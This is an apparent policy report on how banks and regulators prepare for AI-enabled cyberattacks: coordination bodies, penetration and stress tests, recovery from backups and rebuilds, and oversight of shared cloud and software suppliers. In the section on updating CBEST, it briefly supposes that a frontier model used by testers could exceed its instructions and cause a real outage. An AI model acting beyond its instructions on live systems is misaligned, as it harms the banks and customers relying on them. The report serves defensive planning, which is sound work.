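The American government is trying to coordinate repairs more directly. In an executive order in June, President Trump told federal agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). CNA reports that in July the government launched Gold Eagle, through which AI developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies coordinate fixes and share information on flaws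 that advanced models find. If it works well, it could spare a maintainer those 20 duplicate reports. But foreign banks may hesitate to report unpatched flaws to it, because US agencies also hack other countries' systems.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which the Bank of England and the US Treasury co-chair, concentrates on cooperation between authorities. In December 2025 the G7 adopted principles for responding to cyber incidents collectively. Cash.Online's *G7 veröffentlichen Leitlinien für gemeinsame Cyberabwehr im Finanzsektor* reports that the principles cover how to start, escalate and end a joint response, how to exchange technical information, and how to keep public messages consistent. They also recommend clear confidentiality rules and regular meetings in person, because people are more willing to share bad news with someone they know.

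In May 2026 the G7 Cyber Expert Group finished an exercise that simulated a large cyberattack across all seven countries and adopted a plan to hold such exercises more often, according to HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). Bailey told the Treasury Committee in July that the group would significantly speed up and expand its work on AI. The clearest public result came in October, when G7 finance leaders approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI. A Japanese official said the exercises could include private firms and that authorities would use the results to revise their manuals, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*.

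The G7 leaves out many important financial centres, including South Korea, where attackers used AI against banks that autumn. The FSB is broader, and its members include both the United States and China. In May Anthropic agreed to Bailey's request to brief FSB members on what Mythos could do, although some authorities doubted that geopolitical tensions would allow a coordinated global response, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026). The two countries can discuss what models can do, but it is hard to imagine them exchanging lists of unpatched flaws in their own banks.

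### Could banks share their defences too?

In the July letter, Bailey said the authorities would consider whether the industry needed to cooperate more, including on information sharing and "cyber-protection infrastructures". Bailey didn't describe these in the letter, but returned to cyberattacks in a lecture in Zurich on 9 November.

Banks could set up a joint service to search the software libraries they all use. If 20 banks each spend £1 million a year searching the same code, they spend £20 million in total. A joint service could spend £5 million on a more thorough search and £5 million on paying maintainers to fix what it finds, which would still halve the banks' spending. Paying maintainers matters because the existing help is mostly computing. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in grants for open-source software, according to iAfrica's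 *Banks Brace for Wave of AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. Maintainers can use the credits to draft patches, but the credits don't pay for the time needed to review them.

The service would also be an attractive target, since it would hold a list of unfixed flaws. Australia's cyber agency, ASD, points out that a harness that can find and patch flaws can also exploit them.

A shared defence can also fail at every bank at once. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in *When machines attack* (2026) that one provider's disruption or policy decision could affect firms in many countries. Banks would therefore be safer sharing the search for flaws than sharing the systems customers use to reach their money. If the joint search stops for a week, the banks lose some protection but can still make payments.

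Better incident reporting could also help firms and authorities defend together. In 2025 the FSB finished a common format, called FIRE, that would let a bank send much the same information to several authorities. Later that year the European Commission proposed letting EU firms satisfy several laws by reporting an incident once, through a single entry point. Both would save time during an attack, but other banks benefit only if the authorities quickly share useful information with them.

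The new British rules won't require firms to report near misses. A scheme like the one NASA has run for American pilots since 1976 could help fill this gap. Pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties, and staff remove the names and publish the lessons. A similar scheme would let a bank that stopped an intruder warn other banks without telling customers or giving its supervisor a reason to penalise it. It would need to be much faster than NASA's, since attackers may move on to the next bank within hours.

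### What are the objections?

Competition law generally allows firms to share information about cyber threats. It stops competitors from exchanging information that helps them avoid competing, such as planned prices, and a description of a security flaw doesn't do that. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to be a problem. A 2015 law added an explicit exemption, which lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 before Congress temporarily renewed it. In the EU, DORA allows financial firms to share threat information within trusted groups if they follow competition rules.

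Joint decisions are harder to defend legally than sharing information. If 20 banks agree to stop buying from a supplier until it fixes a security flaw, the agreement may be sensible, but it could also be an illegal boycott. An information-sharing group can avoid this by passing on the facts and letting each bank decide. Separate decisions also make it slightly less likely that all 20 will disconnect on the same day.

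Leaks are a more serious objection, because labels and confidentiality rules work only if people obey them. Within weeks of announcing Mythos, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to it, iAfrica reports. There was no sign at the time that they meant harm. To limit the damage from leaks, groups can share instructions for spotting an attack with thousands of firms but should give a working exploit only to the few who need it to write or test the patch.

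Critics can also object that the Bank of England's forum helps the firms that need it least. Membership depends on a firm's importance to the financial system, not on which AI models it can use, but a bank without a strong model has little experience to share. In May only about 40 organisations, most of them American, had access to Mythos. Access to strong models has since widened, but small banks are still not members of the forum. The published articles help them a little. Including the companies that write their software, which are also missing from the forum's published list of participants, might help them more.

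There is little published evidence that sharing information reduces losses, and this is perhaps the hardest objection to answer. In 2024 the FCA relayed the view that forums such as CMORG and FS-ISAC "can be highly effective", but gave no figures for losses avoided. Simply comparing members with other firms wouldn't settle the question, because members tend to be large banks with good security teams and might do better anyway. A group that encourages honesty may also record more incidents because its members stop hiding them.

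It would be easier to measure whether warnings arrive in time to be useful. A group could record when the first member reported an attack, when the others received the warning and when each of them fixed the vulnerability. The South Korean campaign would be a good case because the attacks became known over several weeks. Investigators could check whether later targets had been warned about the earlier break-ins, and whether the warned targets fared better than the others.

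## How would the system cope with several firms down at once?

Some banks will get a warning too late, and several could be down at once. The harm would depend on how fast they recover and whether anyone can make their most urgent payments in the meantime. Tests can show part of this in advance, though the most realistic ones usually cover one bank at a time.

### Can an attacker get in?

The Bank of England has run a penetration test called CBEST since 2014. An intelligence company first studies who might attack the firm being tested and how. Testers then use the same methods on the firm's live systems, and only a handful of its staff know that the attack is a test. This shows whether the firm's security team notices an intruder. AISI's cyber ranges can't show this because no security team is monitoring them.

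The EU has a similar scheme under DORA. Authorities choose the most important firms, and each must run a test on live systems at least every three years, with an attack phase of at least 12 weeks. Firms that share a supplier can also test it together, which is the closest these tests come to simulating disruption at several firms at once.

The Bank publishes anonymised summaries of what CBEST testers find. Many of the problems are familiar, such as weak passwords, badly configured systems and monitoring that misses the testers.

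Testers can't disable a live payment system, so they stop once they have shown that they could. Their work may reveal that an attacker could shut down a bank's payments, but it provides little evidence of how long the outage would last.

The results also go out of date. If a bank has a test every three years, its latest results are 18 months old on average. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the hacking tasks that AI models can complete get about 14 times longer in that time. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. An obvious change would be to let the testers use frontier models under tight limits, since a model that exceeded its instructions could cause a real outage.

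### Can a bank recover?

In its 2024 cyber stress test, the ECB told 109 banks to assume that an attack had beaten all their defences and corrupted the databases of their core systems. Every bank answered a questionnaire, and 28 also had to carry out an actual recovery and prove that it had worked.

The ECB concluded that banks generally had recovery plans, but it wanted them to meet their own recovery targets, understand their dependence on IT suppliers and better estimate what an attack would cost. It gave each bank its own feedback and published only general conclusions.

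The 28 recoveries are better evidence than the questionnaires, because people tend to overrate plans they have never tried. KPMG (2026) reports that more than nine in ten banking executives thought they could withstand large-scale AI disruption, although around half had run only one scenario test for it and over a quarter had run none. KPMG sells advice on this subject. Its main concern was banks' growing reliance on AI, but confidence without testing is just as unreliable when the threat is an attacker.

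The FPC's tests focus on the whole financial system. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the 2022 round showed that firms need ways to soften the effects of a missing payment as well as other ways to send it. For example, a bank can lend a customer money until their delayed wages arrive. The FPC revised its impact tolerance for payments because of that test.

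In the 2024 round, firms that provide or use wholesale services supplied data on hypothetical disruptions and discussed their responses in workshops. Many needed to better understand their own role in keeping the system stable. The FCA also confirmed how its principle of treating customers fairly applies when a bank has to choose which payments to make first. A bank with little working capacity might need to send one £500 million margin payment before 10,000 ordinary transfers, and its staff need to know in advance whether they are allowed to.

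### Who knows what to do?

Firms rehearse decisions like these together in sector exercises. In November 2013, about 220 people from British firms and authorities took part in Waking Shark II, which simulated a hostile state's three-day attack on wholesale markets. Afterwards the organisers recommended choosing a single industry body to coordinate communication. They also reminded banks with two supervisors to report incidents to both.

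A more recent exercise, Quantum Dawn VIII, tested several problems at once. It was led by SIFMA, an American trade association for securities firms, and had over 900 participants from more than 100 institutions. In the scenario, a fictional market infrastructure suffered a cyber outage and had to be cut off and later reconnected. A major transatlantic cable was also severed, and a hurricane threatened the American East Coast. SIFMA said the overlapping events stretched resources thin, as would happen if 20 banks all needed the same specialists. It promised a public report on the lessons.

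Authorities used the G7's exercise in May to try out improvements they had made after earlier simulations, according to HM Treasury. The Treasury's announcement includes no findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvements worked.

### The new British programme

| Test | Date | Scenario | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMORG's simulation, SIMEX26 | October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Whether firms and authorities can agree on a response |
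| Stress test, CORST26 | April 2026 to summer 2027 | Disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers | Which services firms could keep going, and the effects on the system |
| Authorities' exercise | December 2026 | Several frontier AI incidents at once | Whether the authorities can coordinate |
| Updated CBEST | In preparation | Attacks on one firm, with newer methods | Whether intruders get in and anyone notices |
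| 2027 stress test | 2027 | Disruption related to frontier AI | How firms and the sector would restore services |

The Bank aligned the 2026 stress test with CMORG's simulation. This is useful because the stress test can reveal that promises made in the simulation were unrealistic. A bank might say in October that it would move its payments to another cloud provider, then find during the stress test that the move takes nine days.

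Bailey wrote in July that the FPC's tests and the Bank's other cyber tests would probably need to give more weight to simultaneous disruption at many firms and in technology supply chains. The 2027 stress test is the best opportunity to do that. If each bank assumes that it alone is down, 20 banks could submit good plans that all rely on the same response firm. The Bank could add up the help that the banks expect and compare the total with what is available.

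These tests mostly leave out falling markets, which could make an outage much more dangerous. The Bank tests market stress separately, in its system-wide exploratory scenario, where banks, insurers and funds work out how they would react to a shock and to each other. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next round, but the Bank had made no decision by October. A scenario in which payments stop while share prices fall would test both problems together.

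### Do exercises only prepare people for attacks they expect?

Critics can fairly say that participants in an exercise face only attacks the organisers thought of. Participants also know that the exercise will end by the evening.

The criticism applies less to recovery. A bank that can rebuild its payment service from nothing can do so whether the attacker used a stolen password or a previously unknown flaw. Many of the problems that exercises uncover, such as a missing phone number or two people who each think the other is in charge, would matter in almost any crisis. Some exercises have also led to lasting changes. Sheltered Harbor, an American scheme for protecting account data, grew out of exercises that banks and the government held in 2015.

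The secrecy of the cyber test results is harder to defend. Oakes recalls in *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world* that annual stress tests of banks' capital helped to make the system more resilient after the financial crisis. The Bank of England publishes each bank's results from those tests, which puts pressure on the weak banks. It publishes only general themes from its cyber tests, often long afterwards.

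The authorities have good reason not to name the banks that recover slowly, since attackers would read the list too, but they could publish totals. They could report, for example, that 12 of 20 banks restored payments within a day, that the slowest took six days, and that all but two improved on a second attempt. Outsiders could then judge whether the system was getting safer, which they can't do from a statement that banks should "mature their understanding".

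### Why might last night's backup be useless?

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October, "It's not enough now to assume that the cyber attackers won't get through". Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reports that British supervisors have been encouraging the largest banks to look at how they would recover from an attack much more severe than an ordinary outage.

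Many banks keep a second copy of their data that updates within seconds. This works well if a data centre catches fire. But if an attacker changes customers' account balances, the wrong balances reach the second copy within seconds too.

Nightly backups spread damage more slowly, but if an intruder has been inside for three weeks, all of the last 21 may contain a way back in, such as a hidden program or an extra administrator account. Attackers also try to delete backups, and they often succeed if the backup system accepts the same administrator passwords as everything else.

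The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) lists immutable backups among the arrangements firms should have for vital services. Nobody can change or delete an immutable backup before a set date, even with an administrator's password. This prevents an attacker from destroying the backup, but it also preserves any errors already in the balances when the bank made the copy.

A bank can restore its balances from a backup and get its programs from a safer source. A backed-up balance may be wrong, but it is only a number and can't let an attacker back in, as a compromised program could.

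### What does it take to rebuild from nothing?

That is the idea behind a bare-metal rebuild. Cyprus Mail uses "bare metal" differently, for a separate system that takes over when the main one fails, which is closer to a stand-in facility. A rebuild has roughly these steps:

1. Get clean machines, or wipe the old ones completely, including the built-in software that starts them up.
2. Rebuild the network and the directory that controls who can log in to what. Almost everything else needs the directory.
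3. Install the operating systems and payment software from copies kept offline, and fix whatever let the attacker in. Otherwise the same exploit will work again.
4. Load the account data and check it.
5. Replace all passwords and encryption keys, since the attacker may have copied them.
6. Add the payments made since the last good copy, compare the results with other banks' records, and test the service before customers use it.

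The bank has to prepare for this long before an attack. The rebuild may get stuck at the start if the rebuild instructions are on the company network, or if the password for the offline copies is in a program that needs the directory.

Loading the data can take a long time, even before anyone checks the balances. If the payment service needs 50 terabytes of data and the bank can copy one gigabyte a second, loading takes about 14 hours. At a quarter of that speed, it takes about 56 hours.

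The best-known public example of a large rebuild is that of the shipping company Maersk, which reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days after the NotPetya attack in 2017. Maersk was lucky that a power cut had taken one copy of its directory offline in Ghana, because the malware wiped every other working copy. A bank could restore its most important services first and reopen before rebuilding everything, but it would also have to make its accounts balance to the penny.

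The FPC didn't set a time limit for rebuilds in its November record. Bailey had written in July that the Bank was considering whether to expect better recovery options for the systems most critical to financial stability, and a time limit would be a natural part of any such expectation.

### A vault for account data

Sheltered Harbor sets standards for protecting customer records in case an attacker destroys both a bank's records and all the backups. Every night, a participating bank copies its most important account data into a standard format, encrypts the copy and stores it in a vault that is isolated from its other systems, where nobody can change it. The bank or its service provider keeps the vault.

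The standard format matters because the bank may not have a working system to load the data into. It can arrange in advance for another bank or a service provider to load the data instead, so customers can see their balances and use some of their money while the bank rebuilds.

A vault can still hold wrong data if an attacker altered the balances before the nightly copy. Simple checks catch some of these changes. If a customer had £900 yesterday, received £200 and spent £50, the balance should be £1,050, so a balance of £5,050 would stand out. But if the attacker also invented a payment of £4,000 to that customer, the figures would add up, and the bank would need the sender's records to find the false entry. Vaults should therefore keep older copies as well as the latest one.

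### What could a stand-in facility do?

A stand-in facility provides a minimum level of service while the normal system is down. Card networks already do something similar when a customer's bank doesn't respond. They can approve small purchases on the bank's behalf, within limits it set beforehand.

A stand-in for bank transfers would also need a rough estimate of each customer's balance, perhaps from a vault, and its own connection to the payment system with its own encryption keys. It would have to record every payment so that the bank could add them to its accounts later. If it ran the same software as the bank, the same exploit could take it down too.

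According to The Paypers, Janet Bastiman of Napier AI argued that firms should keep detecting financial crime during a disruption. Napier sells tools for this, but her point is sound, because an attack would give criminals a good opportunity to slip false payments through an emergency system with fewer checks.

An operator that has a backup system may not use it when the main one fails. In 2014 the Bank of England arranged a backup for its large-payments system, using a separate service from the bank-messaging company SWIFT. In October that year the main system failed for about nine hours, and the Bank chose to repair it instead of switching over. Switching is risky too, and it is tempting to wait when a repair seems close. A rule such as "switch after four hours unless the service is already back" would make the decision easier.

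### Three days without payments

Suppose the example bank's customers send 100,000 payments a day, of which 5,000 are urgent, such as wages and house purchases. At 6 a.m. on Monday an attacker disables the payment service. Rebuilding it properly takes three days.

| Option | Before normal service returns | Normal service returns | Payments then waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore last night's backup, which contains the intruder | Payments work from noon on Monday until the attacker strikes again at 6 a.m. on Tuesday | 6 a.m. on Friday | 325,000 |
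| Bare-metal rebuild | No payments | 6 a.m. on Thursday | 300,000 |
| Rebuild, plus a vault that another firm can load within a day | From Tuesday, customers can see their balances and withdraw some cash | 6 a.m. on Thursday | 300,000 |
| Rebuild, plus a stand-in that starts within four hours | The 5,000 urgent payments go through each day | 6 a.m. on Thursday | 285,000 |

If the backup had been clean, restoring it would have been by far the best option, and payments would have been working again by lunchtime. The bank has to choose before it knows whether the backup is clean, so it should be able to check backups quickly on an isolated machine.

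The stand-in barely reduces the queue, but it gets the 15,000 payments people need most through on time. It works best alongside the vault, which sends no payments in this example but could give the stand-in its list of balances.

The disruption continues after Thursday. If the rebuilt service can handle 150,000 payments a day and customers keep sending 100,000 new ones, the queue of 300,000 payments takes another six days to clear.

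If all 20 banks were down, they would have 100,000 urgent payments a day between them. A shared stand-in that could handle 40,000 would leave 60,000 unmade, and someone would have to decide whether wages come before house purchases. The FPC reports that the Bank and industry are trying to settle such questions in advance by identifying the minimum activities that must continue or return first. They have started with retail and wholesale payments and sterling rates markets, including the settlement of British government bonds. The Bank also plans a Systemic Resilience Council to coordinate action with senior industry figures.

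### Who decides to cut a bank off?

A bank can disconnect itself, its trading partners can refuse its connections, and the operator of a payment system can suspend it under the system's rules. They may disagree about whether to cut the bank off. The Bank of England operates the main British system for large payments, so it may itself have to decide whether to suspend a bank.

In July 2024, ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which provides banking systems to small Indian banks. The operator of India's retail payment systems cut C-Edge off to protect everyone else, and nearly 300 small banks lost access to those systems. It reconnected the company a day later, after a security review. Those banks handled only about 0.5% of the country's payments, so the decision was much easier than it would be for a supplier whose banks handled half.

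Disconnecting a firm after a cyberattack can also leave it short of cash. In November 2023, ransomware hit an American unit of ICBC, China's largest bank. BNY Mellon, which settled the unit's trades in US government bonds, disconnected it. A messenger reportedly carried trade details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The unit temporarily owed BNY Mellon about $9 billion, and its parent had to put in money to repay the debt.

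The USB stick was a crude version of what the FPC's 2024 test recommended: keeping some links to market infrastructures open, depending on the risk. For example, a payment system could close its direct network link to a compromised bank but still accept a short list of payments through another channel, after a person has checked them.

Reconnecting takes longer because other firms want proof that the intruder has gone. A&O Shearman points out that AI agents try many routes at once, so a firm has much more activity to investigate before it can give reliable assurances. Firms are starting to use AI for the investigation, but its mistakes can end up in official reports if nobody checks its work.

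If 20 banks have been attacked and each wants proof from the other 19 that it is safe to reconnect, they need 380 separate assurances, but only 20 if they all accept the same kind of independent report. The G7 Cyber Expert Group published best practice for reconnection in 2025, and it would be sensible to agree on a common report before the next large attack.

There is also pressure to reconnect too soon. International guidance from 2016 says market infrastructures should be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption, but also warns them not to make matters worse by hurrying. Two hours is realistic after a power cut, but it is very little time to find an intruder who may have altered the records.

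### What can central banks supply?

Central banks can lend to firms that are short of cash. They can also keep the payment system open late, so a bank that recovers at 5 p.m. can still make that day's payments.

A central bank's records can also help a bank work out what happened after its last good backup, because they show the large payments settled between banks. For small payments, the central bank usually sees only the total that one bank owes another. It can tell a bank that it owed a competitor £40 million on Monday, but not which customers' payments made up that total.

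Central banks also supply banknotes. If five million customers each wanted an extra £100, they would need £500 million, a small fraction of the more than £80 billion of Bank of England notes in circulation. The difficulty would be getting the notes to people, because cash machines have to check a customer's balance before dispensing money.

### Who would pay for all this?

Neither Bailey's letter nor the FPC's record includes a cost for a stand-in facility or a decision about who would pay for it. Suppose a facility for the 20 banks costs £60 million a year and would reduce the damage from a three-day outage at all of them from £3 billion to £1 billion. If such an outage happens once every 20 years, the facility prevents an average of £100 million of damage a year, which is more than it costs, so it is worth building.

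But most of the savings might go to customers and other companies. If the banks' own losses fall by only £600 million, the banks save £30 million a year and spend £60 million, so they wouldn't build it voluntarily.

The authorities could require banks to pay, perhaps according to how many payments each one sends. If the banks passed on the £60 million cost, it would come to about 1p for each of the roughly five billion payments made through Britain's Faster Payments system in a year. Taxpayers could pay instead, since the benefits are widely spread, but many would reasonably ask why banks can't insure their own service. The FPC wants to explore whether the sector could adopt some cyber resilience solutions more widely "for the public good", which might mean sharing something that a few large banks have already built.

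A shared facility could also give banks less reason to spend money on rebuilding their systems in three days instead of ten, because they would know that someone else will make their urgent payments. The authorities could limit this by charging banks for each day they use the facility and admitting only those that have shown they can rebuild.

Engineers may be harder to find than money. The same people would have to patch systems, practise rebuilds and replace encryption that future quantum computers could break. The NCSC's timetable has organisations moving their most important systems to new encryption by the end of 2031, and the FPC wants the firms with the greatest systemic impact to be ahead of that schedule. Some of the work overlaps, because all three jobs require an accurate list of a bank's systems. The Bank of England says that its interventions should be proportionate and shouldn't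 be expected to eliminate disruption. If there are too few engineers, it makes sense to start with the payments people can't wait three days for.

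## Who oversees the suppliers that many firms share?

Even a bank that can rebuild its payment service in three days needs somewhere to run it. If its cloud provider is down, the bank's supervisor can ask the bank why it had no alternative, but until recently British and EU supervisors had little power to question the provider itself. They relied on banks to write audit rights and recovery targets into their contracts. Each bank could then question its provider, but would not learn how many other banks depended on the same one.

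### How concentrated are the suppliers?

In 2020 over 65% of British financial firms used the same four cloud providers, according to the Treasury's proposal to oversee such suppliers. In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey on firms' use of AI, the three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the AI model providers. In the United States, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found in 2024 that three companies supplied the core account-keeping software of more than 70% of banks.

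These figures show how many firms use a supplier but don't measure how much each firm depends on it. A bank that keeps its training videos on Amazon's cloud counts the same as one that runs its payments there. Firms may not yet depend heavily on AI models. According to QA Financial, the FSB found in 2025 that firms relied on a small group of generative AI vendors but apparently made limited use of the technology in critical functions.

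British regulators should know more once the new rules on reporting supplier arrangements take effect next year.

### Nine British designations

The UK's regime for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025, but no supplier came under it until 13 July 2026, three days after the Treasury announced the first four designations. These cover the European or British subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

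On 17 November the Treasury added five more firms to its list of critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is on the list because of Aladdin, the software many investment firms use to manage their portfolios. Bloomberg supplies market data, Broadridge processes trades, and Bottomline and Form3 connect banks to payment systems. These additions matter because a bank that uses none of the four cloud companies could still lose access to payment systems if Form3 failed.

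The Treasury usually designates a company on the regulators' recommendation, though it can do so without one. It designates a whole legal entity, but the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system. For each of these services, the supplier must work out the longest disruption the system could tolerate, much as a bank does for its important business services. Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026) reports that suppliers must also run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents.

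### How do the EU and the United States do it?

Under DORA, the three European Supervisory Authorities choose which suppliers to oversee, partly from the registers of contracts that firms must keep. They had designated 19 by July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. Their list overlaps with the British one but also includes consultancies, data centre operators and three telecoms companies.

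The American approach is much older and doesn't require anyone to designate a supplier first. Since 1962, the Bank Service Company Act has let bank regulators examine certain work that outside companies do for banks, such as bookkeeping, as if the banks were doing it on their own premises.

| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Nine suppliers that the Treasury has designated | 19 suppliers that the ESAs have designated, chosen for their importance and how hard they are to replace | Any company doing covered work for a bank; examiners concentrate on the riskiest |
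| Main duties | Map, test and assess systemic services; report major incidents | Give information, accept inspections, and follow recommendations or explain why not | Meet the standards that apply to the bank; tell client banks about disruptions likely to last four hours or more |
| What overseers can inspect | Systemic services to finance | Services to EU financial firms; sites outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authorities don't object | Work done for banks |
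| Sanctions | Public criticism, or limits or a ban on supplying financial firms; no fines | Daily fines for refusing to cooperate; as a last resort, national supervisors can make firms stop using the supplier | Enforcement orders, and pressure through client banks |

The toughest British and European sanctions would be very hard to use. If regulators banned Amazon from serving British banks, they would cause the outage they are trying to prevent, and Amazon knows this. The EU's fines are easier to use but small. A supplier that refuses to cooperate can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total. A supplier that cooperates but rejects a recommendation is not fined.

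Regulators' distance from the parent companies is another problem. Amazon's outage of October 2025 began in Virginia and disrupted British banks, but the Treasury designated a Luxembourg subsidiary. That subsidiary can answer questions about its own contracts, but it may not control software written in Seattle. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report similar doubts about how much control European overseers will have over cloud providers. British and EU authorities have agreed to share information, which should at least spare them from asking the same questions twice. American examiners are closer to the parent companies, but the law they use covers suppliers to banks, and the credit union regulator lost a similar power at the end of 2001.

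### Do AI developers fall under any of this?

None of the nine British designations went to a company that mainly develops AI models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models through their clouds, so the regulators could look at a model service if enough firms depended on it. The House of Commons Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

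In the EU, overseers have started asking critical suppliers how they manage AI-related risks. Cyprus Mail reports that the answers have already influenced the oversight plan for 2027, when AI will feature more prominently in examinations. The oversight covers how a cloud provider handles AI, including attacks that use it. In the United States, oversight of an AI company would probably depend on what its model does for the bank. Bookkeeping is covered, but it is less clear whether searching a bank's code for flaws would be.

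All three regimes oversee suppliers based on what they sell to financial firms, so they cover only half of the AI problem. If 20 banks use the same model to check payments and it fails, the developer is like any other shared supplier. But a criminal can use a model to attack those 20 banks even if none of them is a customer of the developer. Designating the developer as a supplier would give regulators some influence over the reliability of its service to banks, but almost none over what it lets other people do with the model.

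### Small suppliers, free software, telephones and electricity

The British government expects the number of designations to stay small. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the authorities also had to think about suppliers below the threshold, because some of them serve several sectors. C-Edge, the supplier to small Indian banks, would probably have been below the threshold, since its clients handled so few of the country's payments.

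Open-source software is even harder to oversee because there may be no supplier to designate. The volunteers who maintain a payment library have no contract with the banks that use it and no money to pay for resilience tests. Rules can instead apply to companies that put the library into products they sell. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does this, with lighter duties for foundations that support open-source projects. Since 11 September 2026, anyone selling software or connected devices in the EU has had to report a flaw that attackers are exploiting and give a first warning within 24 hours. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that this also applies to companies outside the EU, but that standalone cloud services are mostly exempt. A bank that downloads the library and builds it into its own program has to manage the risks itself.

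Telecoms and energy companies have their own regulators, which may not consider banks when they set security requirements. The FPC included both sectors in its July discussion of shared dependencies, and UK Finance (2026) concluded from this that suppliers can matter even if they haven't been designated. A financial regulator can ask a bank how long its generators will run, but it can't tell the electricity network whose power to restore first.

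### Could new laws fill the gaps?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the main British attempt to oversee shared suppliers. It would extend rules from 2018 that cover energy, transport, health, water and some digital services, but not finance. The Bill could still help banks indirectly, because it would cover data centres above a certain size and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee standalone data centres with at least one megawatt of computing load, and those that a company runs only for itself with at least ten, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

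These companies would have to report an incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. They would have to report serious breaches even if nothing had yet been disrupted, which would cover some incidents that the financial regulators' new reporting rules miss. They would then have to warn customers likely to be affected. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that fines could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. As a share of turnover, that is about eight times the maximum for a supplier under DORA.

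Regulators could also designate smaller companies as critical suppliers. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, told MPs in February that size was an imperfect guide to risk and that this power would deal with the exceptions (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026)). But the power is meant for suppliers to the sectors the Bill covers. A small company that sells payment software only to banks could therefore fall outside it and also be too small for the Treasury's regime.

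Sources disagree about what the Bill would do about AI developers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the amendment as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, and argued that a developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. A month later, a committee of MPs still counted the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of legal powers to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Both readings can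 be right, because a minister may gain wide legal powers while developers have no new duties until the regulations are written.

The Bill isn't law yet. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that it was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Some peers think the Bill is too narrow. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator that could recommend adding new sectors as threats emerged, but the government has so far rejected the idea.

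The European Commission published its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence on 7 July, and the ESAs built on it in their statement later that month. The plan is policy and can't legally bind suppliers. For now, the binding duties come from DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models against cyberattacks.

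Under a law that Singapore's parliament passed on 7 October, large data centres need a licence whichever industries they serve. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres are large enough to need one, and fines can reach 10% of local turnover, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. This approach is simpler than deciding whether a data centre matters more to banks or to hospitals, but it does not address shared software.

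### Does oversight prevent outages or only record them?

It is too early to tell whether the British regime works. Google's London data centre failed three months after the company was designated for oversight, but no overseer could have had a power supply redesigned in that time. The EU designated the suppliers it oversees only in November 2025.

In an older American case, Hurricane Sandy knocked out a processing centre in 2012 belonging to Jack Henry, which supplies software and services to many small banks. Regulators already had the power to examine the company before the storm. The next year they reached a formal agreement with it that required it to improve its disaster recovery. So examiners can get a shared supplier to fix a problem, and one repair then protects all its client banks.

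An overseer can ask a supplier for changes that no single customer could get. Perhaps the most useful would be releasing updates in stages, as in the banks' joint patching plan. Staged release would have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's update in 2024. But neither CrowdStrike nor Cloudflare is among the nine suppliers Britain has designated or the 19 the EU announced in 2025, although each caused an outage at many financial firms. Regulators can more easily spot a supplier with large contracts than one whose small program runs on every machine.

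Even good oversight leaves many firms dependent on the same few suppliers, and it could attract more customers to those suppliers if banks treat designation as an endorsement. The British regulators seem to have anticipated this, since they stress that designation is not authorisation and that firms remain responsible for their own suppliers.

### Should every bank have a second provider?

Neither the UK nor the EU requires firms to have a backup supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes firms plan how they would leave a supplier of critical services, but leaving can take months, so the plan doesn't help during an outage.

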